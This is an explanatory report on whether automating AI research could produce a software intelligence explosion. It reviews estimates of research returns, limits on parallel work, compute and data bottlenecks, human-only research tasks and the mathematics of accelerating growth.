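The estimates also concern training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the models run. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of efficiency have similar returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better capabilities raise the maximum amount of research that humans and AI systems could do together if AI labour were unlimited, but only greater efficiency increases the supply of that labour. In that model, progress can't keep accelerating on capability gains alone. Efficiency gains alone would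 also be of little use if the AI systems were poor researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably change little.

Chan and colleagues suspect that having more researchers cannot make up for lacking a genius. If they are right, capability gains could make the true r higher than the estimates. Ho and Whitfill point out that measuring progress by intelligence could also lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

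Most estimates leave out post-training, which is what developers do to a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which single post-training techniques often improved performance in particular domains as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Eth and Davidson guess that counting these gains, together with methods that let models think faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two. That seems generous, because r compares growth rates, so post-training raises it permanently only if such gains keep coming. The denominator also has to include the effort of finding them.

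The growth of compute is the source of bias most likely to matter for a software intelligence explosion. All the AI estimates come from years when researchers had rapidly increasing numbers of chips for experiments, and some of the improvements they found pay off only at a large scale. If some of the progress credited to researchers came from the added compute, r would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing.

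Ho and Whitfill roughly estimate the size of this effect using a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, increasing labour alone gives only a third of the return. An r of 1.9 falls to about 0.6, and all their central estimates fall below 1. The correction is uncertain because the two-thirds weight comes from OpenAI's spending and an assumption of competitive markets, but it would have to be considerably smaller to leave most of the estimates above 1. The historical evidence alone therefore doesn't justify treating an r above 1 with fixed chips as the expected case.

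### How much research can run in parallel

The Jones equation has a further problem at the scale of an automated workforce. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of improvements by 2<sup>λ</sup>, however many are already at work. The equation therefore implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Economists wrote it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. This problem hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal if millions of AI researchers replace a few thousand people.

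In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that research can use only so many workers at a time. Trammell imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. With today's tools, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". An example in AI research is software that coordinates a team of AI agents on one project.

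Trammell argues that a company with many chips could not simply run every experiment at once and keep the best result, because there are far too many possibilities. Even if each setting were a single binary digit, a model with ten trillion settings would have two to the power of ten trillion possible versions. Some training calculations also have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make each one proportionally shorter. A million AI researchers also need different plans and a way to learn from one another's results. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

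AI researchers would have advantages too. New copies wouldn't need years of education, and they could share code and experimental records directly. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, and he thinks automation will probably still cause a technological explosion. But after that increase, progress could come to depend on how fast coordination methods improve.

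The averages from Chan and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If better coordination also doubles the number who can work usefully at once, the original calculation stands. If that number rises by only 80 per cent, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At about 65 per cent, software quality doubles at regular intervals. Below that, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though researchers' estimate of r is 1.39. These outcomes broadly match the cases Trammell distinguishes.

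Trammell's argument weakens only the case for an explosion. If r is below 1, a limit on parallel work doesn't make an explosion more likely. If r is above 1, an explosion no longer necessarily follows, and whether one would happen depends on how quickly coordination improves. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied this.

He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see at what size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Because every group would start from the same software, researchers could also measure λ separately from β.

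## Limits from computing power and data

A software intelligence explosion would multiply the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips they use to test their ideas. Nobody can reliably predict whether a change to a training recipe will improve a model, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare the results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptic's argument before disputing it. According to that argument, abundant AI labour could plan experiments better and get more out of each one, but only up to a point. After that, new ideas keep getting harder to find, so each takes more experiments and progress slows.

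### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a company with 10 researchers and enough chips for 10 experiments a day makes 10 improvements a month. It then hires 90 more researchers but buys no more chips. If researchers and experiments are perfect complements, so that every improvement needs both a researcher and a daily experiment, the company still makes 10 improvements a month, because the new researchers have no experiments to run. If they are perfect substitutes, so that each researcher and each daily experiment adds half an improvement a month on its own, output rises to 55.

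Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When the relative price of two inputs changes by 1 per cent, σ is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs changes the ratio in which it uses them. Perfect complements have a σ of zero. In the usual formula, adding researchers while the number of chips stays fixed can raise the pace of progress without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

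Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should buy much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu gathered data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations.

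The first specification uses the amount of compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments. If a company's largest training run becomes ten times as big, the same research compute is enough for only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments. This specification gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

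The results diverge because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both specifications, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first, they bought more calculations as these became cheaper, whereas in the second they spent more on experiments even as these became more expensive, presumably because researchers could not replace them. Which specification is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

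The data can't settle that, because companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate isn't very secure either, since it drops below the dividing line, to 0.89, if compute prices are calculated differently.

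### What a ceiling would rule out

Progress can keep accelerating if σ is above 1 and the returns to research effort are high enough. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, lasting acceleration would require progress to speed up even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly for simplicity, so extra AI researchers contribute nothing in its model.

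But a high enough ceiling would still leave room for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require lasting acceleration. With compute fixed at 1, research labour L times its starting level and equal weights on both, the pace of progress relative to the start is:

Y = (½ + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
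| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | none |

At a σ of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in research labour would still raise the pace of progress to ten times its starting level, although progress would later slow as new ideas became harder to find. At a σ of 0.71, the pace could never reach six times its starting level.

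Epoch AI argued that a software explosion would soon stall, based on a figure of about 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings between 2 and 100, and considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research. Those estimates typically come from settings where the amount of labour per unit of capital varied by about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a thousandfold increase. They also don't account for smarter and faster workers. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all staff were as good as the top employee as it would be if all were as good as the median one.

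These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish a better one. Forethought based its view of the ceiling largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. It puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. It defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. A shorter or slower acceleration could still count as an intelligence explosion in this report.

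### Algorithms that need scale

Chips might also limit progress after the experiments are over, because some better algorithms help only in very large training runs. Algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000, according to a widely cited estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by changing the components of small models and measuring how much compute each version needed.

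Together, the tested improvements reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, a common type of language network before the Transformer. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Allowing for untested innovations, including better data, brought the total to about 76.

Scale explains much of the gap. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that early Transformers had a 352-fold advantage. A corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

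Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate very far, from a largest Transformer of 29 million parameters to the leading models of 2023, which had many billions. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTM's results. The study stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models. However, the two changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gain when the researchers raised or lowered the difference in scaling by 25 per cent.

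Growing compute can therefore look like algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains the same modern design in larger runs every year. Its algorithmic efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. If the stock of chips stopped growing, that part of the measured progress would stop too.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas for AI capability, C, in terms of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T. The conventional one is C = A·T, in which better algorithms always help. Their extreme alternative is:

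C = min(A, T)·T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves C unchanged. If T then also rises to 1,000, C rises to 1,000,000. The two formulas give identical results as long as A is below T, so a company could see steady gains from better algorithms until A reached T, when the gains would stop.

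Scale could also make improvements harder to discover. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might look worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, so a company that relied on small tests would discard them.

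Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because growing compute gave them every reason to look for them. If the number of chips were fixed, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but the historical record can't show how many such algorithms there are to find.

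### Getting more out of the same chips

The most direct way around a shortage of large experiments is to learn from small ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that very small language models can be informative about larger ones if researchers tune their training settings thoroughly. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the values a model learns during training, and tried to predict the performance of models with up to 268 million. When they tested 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no reliable pattern. A pattern emerged with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. The smallest models trained in under an hour on a single chip.

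This kind of work would suit a company with plenty of AI researchers and few spare chips. But even the largest of these models is tiny compared with a frontier model, and Lourie and colleagues caution that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate. An influential 2020 study, based partly on small models, concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of training text. A later study found that the two should grow at the same rate. By then, companies had trained several language models on too little text.

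A one-time improvement in extrapolating from small tests would not be enough either. If tests at a thousandth of frontier size were fully informative, a company could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if this multiple then stayed at a thousand, the condition for an explosion would be unchanged. AI researchers would have to keep learning more from ever smaller tests.

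Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given capability, so the number of experiments can grow along with AI labour. This fully answers the objection if researchers can keep testing models at the old level of capability, but it doesn't help if they need near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms also raise the capability of frontier models.

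Forethought counters that algorithmic progress had not slowed by 2025, even though the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier because the largest training runs had grown faster than the total supply of compute. This is a strong point against perfect complements. But leading companies own a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of these experiments each could run may have fallen much less.

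AI systems may also become better at choosing which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight research problems and 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for each attempt. Each model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and their best attempt became the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched this benchmark with 2.3 times less computing time (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

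The advantage of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The world's stock of AI chips doubles more slowly, roughly every seven months by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the models' trend also held in frontier research and continued, better choices could outweigh the loss of new chips for some time. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and they found no acceleration when they compared final scores instead of computing time.

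Other tests were less favourable to AI agents. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), published in May, agents generally did worse when they could decide for themselves how to spend a limited compute budget on language-model experiments. In July, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared how much agents and people could speed up the training of a small language model for a given amount of money. Counting the cost of both AI use and chip time, it estimated that people became better value at a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000. Agents found the easy improvements cheaply and then largely stalled. Newer models may do better, but a company would still need computing power to run even ideally chosen experiments.

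### Experiments on the experiments

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle these questions. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group improves its algorithms. It could also take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in large ones. A third set of experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much of past progress came from each. However, testing an algorithm at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

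Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, using AI agents instead of human teams to save money. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest that researchers and compute are complements.

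Researchers have since carried out parts of this programme on a small scale. Gundlach and colleagues and Lourie and colleagues ran scaling tests. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, deducts from an agent's budget when it generates data, trains models or evaluates them, and lets experimenters vary the total budget while holding everything else fixed. But in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called the existing estimates of substitutability inconclusive and still listed randomised trials inside AI companies among the evidence they wanted.

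### Data

Training also needs data, and the supply of human text is limited. Chan and colleagues report that the stock of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Experts can write more examples for models to imitate, but they may struggle to do so for models that are better than they are.

A shortage of data would matter most if past gains in software came mostly from better data rather than better algorithms, as some researchers argue they did. Ho and Whitfill say that such a finding could lower their estimate of the chance of a software explosion, but they add that AI systems could themselves improve the data by filtering it, checking it and inventing more varied problems. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering web text to be a one-time gain, while the data used after the main training run may be easier to keep expanding.

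In mathematics and coding, developers already have a partial substitute for human text. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. The supply of training material then depends mainly on how many suitable problems and how much compute are available. This eases the data shortage but increases the demand for chips, whose number is fixed in a software explosion.

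Many questions in biology can't be answered by computation alone. A computer can run a program against a thousand tests in seconds, but a laboratory testing whether a drug shrinks tumours in mice has to treat the animals and wait for the effect. The results are also noisier and more expensive to obtain. Developers can use a model to generate as many plausible hypotheses as they like, but they still need experiments to find out which are true.

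AI research is closer to coding, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. But a quick automatic score may be a poor measure of what researchers want. *MLS-Bench* found that when agents saw only part of the feedback, further optimisation could raise their visible scores but worsen performance in settings they couldn't see. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit an explosion to fields where computers can check answers quickly than to prevent one.

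## Research work that AI cannot yet do

Even with enough chips and data, an automated research effort would have to wait for people to do any work that AI could not. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, two of which go to decisions that only people can make and that can't overlap with the other work. If AI does the other eight weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes two weeks, so the speedup is at most fivefold. For a tenfold speedup, the human decisions would have to take one week or less.

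The words "in sequence" matter because people can often share out the remaining work. Researchers can move from tasks AI has taken over to those it can't do, and good work on one task may partly make up for weak work on another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones shows that the overall gain depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

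### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI bases a model on this idea in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). The usual equation for research progress adds all research effort into one number, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo any expert. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is AI's output per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and includes doing them better. The model holds the numbers of researchers and chips fixed.

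The elasticity of substitution σ now describes how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. If AI labour is unlimited and people must do a share s of the tasks, total research capacity is at most (1/s)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup> times what the people could do alone. If people must do one-fifth of the tasks, the limit is 5 times when σ is zero, as before, and 62 times when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value.

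The table shows what the model's formula gives at that value. Each entry is research capacity relative to the human staff working alone.

| AI labour relative to human labour | AI can do 80% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 times | 31 | 64 | 91 |
| 900 times | 52 | 200 | 870 |
| Unlimited | 62 | 370 | 130,000 |

In the 80 per cent column, greater efficiency helps less and less, because people still have to do a fifth of the tasks and those tasks delay the rest. In the top row, greater capability soon stops helping, because the chips supply only nine researchers' worth of work for every human. The total can't exceed ten researchers' worth per human, however many tasks the AI can do. An explosion in this model therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

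Tadepalli measures "fast enough" with two versions of r, the returns to research effort, both of which have to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for the same increase in effort.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of the yearly growth rate (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of staff growth (about 2.4-fold). This gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

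Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Given the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to larger training runs. Capability returns are estimated at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At the central estimate, doubling research effort raises the human limit about elevenfold, when a twofold increase would be enough.

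The capability figure is less reassuring than it looks because, in the model, AI takes over the tasks that take people the least time first. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which experiment to run, so that decision falls among the early tasks, though it could be among the last that AI does well. METR's 96 tasks are also a test suite rather than a sample of AI researchers' daily work. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated the extent to which AI does each, but it has published only the totals.

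The efficiency figure could easily be below 1. It measures research effort by staff alone. If we instead use the mixture of staff and compute from Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate, effort grows by 1.15 a year on the logarithmic scale and the efficiency returns drop to 0.8.

### What the 49 per cent means

To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew random values for six inputs 200,000 times. In 49 per cent of the draws, the returns for both capability and efficiency were above 1, which is the condition for an explosion. In another 37 per cent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in the last 7 per cent neither did.

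The 49 per cent is the share of draws that met the condition when the inputs came from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out experimental compute, and including it could lower the chance of an explosion. In the model, AI also never takes over all research tasks, and AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts only as a gain in efficiency. These two simplifications could make the model understate the chance.

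The condition also differs from an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. A draw can meet the condition even if progress takes decades to speed up noticeably, and it can fail the condition even if progress is very rapid for the first year or two.

The result shows that measuring the rate of efficiency progress would help most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the condition holds, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. The most relevant estimate is that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen 3.2-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8), but it relies on the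 prices of a few open models over a year and a half. AI companies could measure the rate on their own models.

### Low-hanging fruit

By early 2026, AI agents were improving well-studied algorithms without help and then running out of improvements they could find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat the possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples. Agents pick faster for the money but reach only the lower branches. If b is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still on the tree is:

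b·e<sup>−(h+a)</sup> + (1 − b)·e<sup>−h</sup>

Here h is human effort and a is agent effort, each scaled by how quickly it finds apples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.7, that $1 million of agent time adds 1 to a, and that $1 million of human time adds 0.1 to h. With $5 million, agents alone pick 70 per cent of the apples and people alone pick 39 per cent. With $12 million, people alone also pick 70 per cent, and with $20 million they pick 86 per cent, while agents alone still pick 70. A company with a large budget would do best to spend the first $3 million on agents and the rest on people.

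Once agents get stuck and a company goes back to people, each million dollars finds the same proportion of the remaining improvements as it would have without agents. A new model therefore brings a jump in progress but doesn't permanently speed it up. Running the same agent twice doesn't help much, because it finds the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of professional work to an optimisation problem before getting stuck.

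One example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 77 successive records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method invented by humans, cut the time by 21 per cent and has since spread to much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each, using standard programming techniques. In a similar project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found some 20 that helped, for a total gain of about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but most were small adjustments to existing settings.

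The jumps could still add up to self-sustaining acceleration if each generation of models extended the next one's reach by more than its own had grown. That depends on how many problems are just beyond the current limit, which Cunningham and Shetty do not estimate. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who guessed that "a few more" open problems would be solved after the next big advance in models. The hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced later in 2026 suggest that, in mathematics at least, a great many problems were just out of reach.

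The model also fixes the number of apples on the tree, although a human discovery such as Muon may give agents new things to optimise. This makes it too pessimistic about agents. It errs in the other direction by letting a company run as many agents as it likes, which leaves out the limit on AI labour that matters most in Tadepalli's calculation.

### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Cunningham and colleagues expect a growth spurt, meaning a temporary acceleration. Such a spurt can end even if nothing limits the part of the work that AI speeds up. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps that each use half the compute. If AI makes one step ten times as efficient, the run needs 55 per cent of the original compute. If that step needed no compute, the run would still need 50 per cent. Progress may accelerate while the first step improves, but it stalls unless AI starts to improve the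 second as well.

AI will likely first improve the steps whose results can be checked quickly and with little compute, such as making finished models run faster or finding better prompts and tools for them. Network design is harder to improve, because researchers may need a large, slow training run to find out whether a new design works. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to have the most trouble with this kind of work.

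Because of the same unevenness, the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms could keep accelerating while the broad capabilities that raise economic output do not. This could happen if each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds less to broad capabilities than the one before. For example, agents might keep setting records on research benchmarks without finding a way for models to learn quickly in unfamiliar settings.

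An acceleration that starts in a narrow area could broaden. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples while in use. Such an algorithm would help with almost any kind of work.

### What AI researchers did badly in 2026

Outside testers and the companies reported much the same weaknesses in 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR judged it unlikely to fully and reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

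According to Cunningham and colleagues, models in company reports from the first half of the year also usually failed at complex debugging, though they beat people on optimisation problems that the people had 8 to 40 hours to solve. GPT-6 still had this weakness in September. That month, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

Unreliability limits how much research people can hand over to AI. Tadepalli cites a model by Toby Ord in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. A system that completes 20-hour tasks half the time would then complete three-hour tasks 90 per cent of the time, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 17 minutes, and somebody would have to check its work on longer ones. However, METR has found that the length of task AI systems can complete is growing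 at the same rate whether the standard is 50 or 80 per cent success, so a stricter standard would delay automation rather than stop it.

There is good evidence that the gaps are closing. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable results, though still unlikely to automate AI research fully. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have done, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours to produce. These results are impressive, but in each case someone had already chosen the problem.

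Progress at making research decisions is harder to establish. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on tasks that are hard to score as well as on coding and optimisation, where models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The most direct evidence is mostly secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

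Companies also have a strong reason to automate whatever work still needs people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer. One professor predicted that once AI could run whole research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". Companies might do so before AI could choose problems as well as people do. If experiments were cheap enough, a company that accepted somewhat worse choices from AI could still make faster progress than one that waited two weeks for people to make better ones.

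## How fast an explosion could go and where it would stop

Once a company's research no longer had to wait for people, its pace would depend on how much each AI system improved on the last and how long each took to build. Three kinds of growth could result, all of which look steep on a graph but lead to very different outcomes.

| Kind of growth | Capability in successive years |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
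| Faster than exponential, without an asymptote | 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion |
| Towards a vertical asymptote | 12, 15, 20, 30, 60, no finite value |

In the first row, capability doubles every year. In the second, each number is the square of the one before, so the yearly multiplier keeps rising, but capability is finite on every date. In the third, capability is 60 divided by the number of years left before a fixed date, the vertical asymptote. It grows by only 25 per cent in the first year and by 100 per cent in the fourth, and it passes every finite number during the fifth.

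The usual equations for AI research rule out the middle row. They make the rate of improvement proportional to capability raised to a power, which is 1 + λ − β under full automation. If progress accelerates at all, meaning the exponent is even slightly above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord attributes this odd result to the assumption that progress is continuous, whereas in practice an improvement has to go into a working system before it can help find the next one.

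### Infinity in four years

Ord takes the clearest example of an asymptote from a 1985 article by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while human engineers do the work, and that AI systems then take over. When the computers double in speed, the AI engineers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

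2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

But the tenth doubling would have to take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes, which is too little time to make a chip.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how quickly the computers would have to speed up for the total time to stay finite. If the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the nth n² times, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, less than 3 months and so on, and all of them together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, the total grows without limit, with the first hundred generations taking about ten years and the first ten thousand about twenty.

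### Generation time

Ord's correction is that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time between generations keeps shrinking. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If progress is continuous, capability reaches infinity after one year. If each improvement has to wait a year for the next system, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. That growth is extremely fast, but capability stays finite under any fixed generation time, however large the gains, because only finitely many generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

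An asymptote therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero, and to do so quickly enough. If T<sub>n</sub> is the time taken by the nth trip round the loop and ΔA<sub>n</sub> is the capability it adds, Ord's theorem says that there is an asymptote if and only if

Σ T<sub>n</sub> is finite and Σ ΔA<sub>n</sub> is infinite.

In words, all the generations together must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount. The gains can shrink with each generation, as in 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, because the sum of that series eventually passes any finite number.

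The theorem settles a mathematical question but is a poor guide to what would happen within a decade. Ord compares two loops. Suppose the first trip through each takes a year.

In the first loop, the nth trip takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2<sup>A</sup>. Capability has no vertical asymptote, meaning it never becomes infinite in a finite time, but if it starts at 1, it reaches a 620-digit number after little more than two years. In the second loop, capability also starts at 1, and the nth trip takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds 1/n to it. Capability roughly triples in two years and reaches its asymptote after about a century.

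Measurements over a few months can't show which kind of growth is under way either. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent and so on, it would rise about 300-fold in a year without heading for an asymptote. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and found that three had sped up. Two separate straight lines fitted those three best, which suggests a single step up to a faster pace, apparently because of reasoning models. This is evidence against smooth acceleration towards an asymptote so far, but we can infer little from it about what full automation would do.

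### How short the loops can get

The loops vary widely in length. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and a change to the software around a model takes seconds.

Training runs are the hardest to avoid. According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a leading model took about three months to train. Epoch AI found that runs had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but it also calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

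That limit arises because starting a run earlier gives it more computing time before a fixed end date but means using less advanced methods. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves an amount proportional to T·e<sup>−gT</sup>, which is greatest when T = 1/g. If software improves threefold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold, g is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months. If software improved ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, g would be about 11 and the best length about 33 days. Companies would have good reason to shorten their runs as progress sped up.

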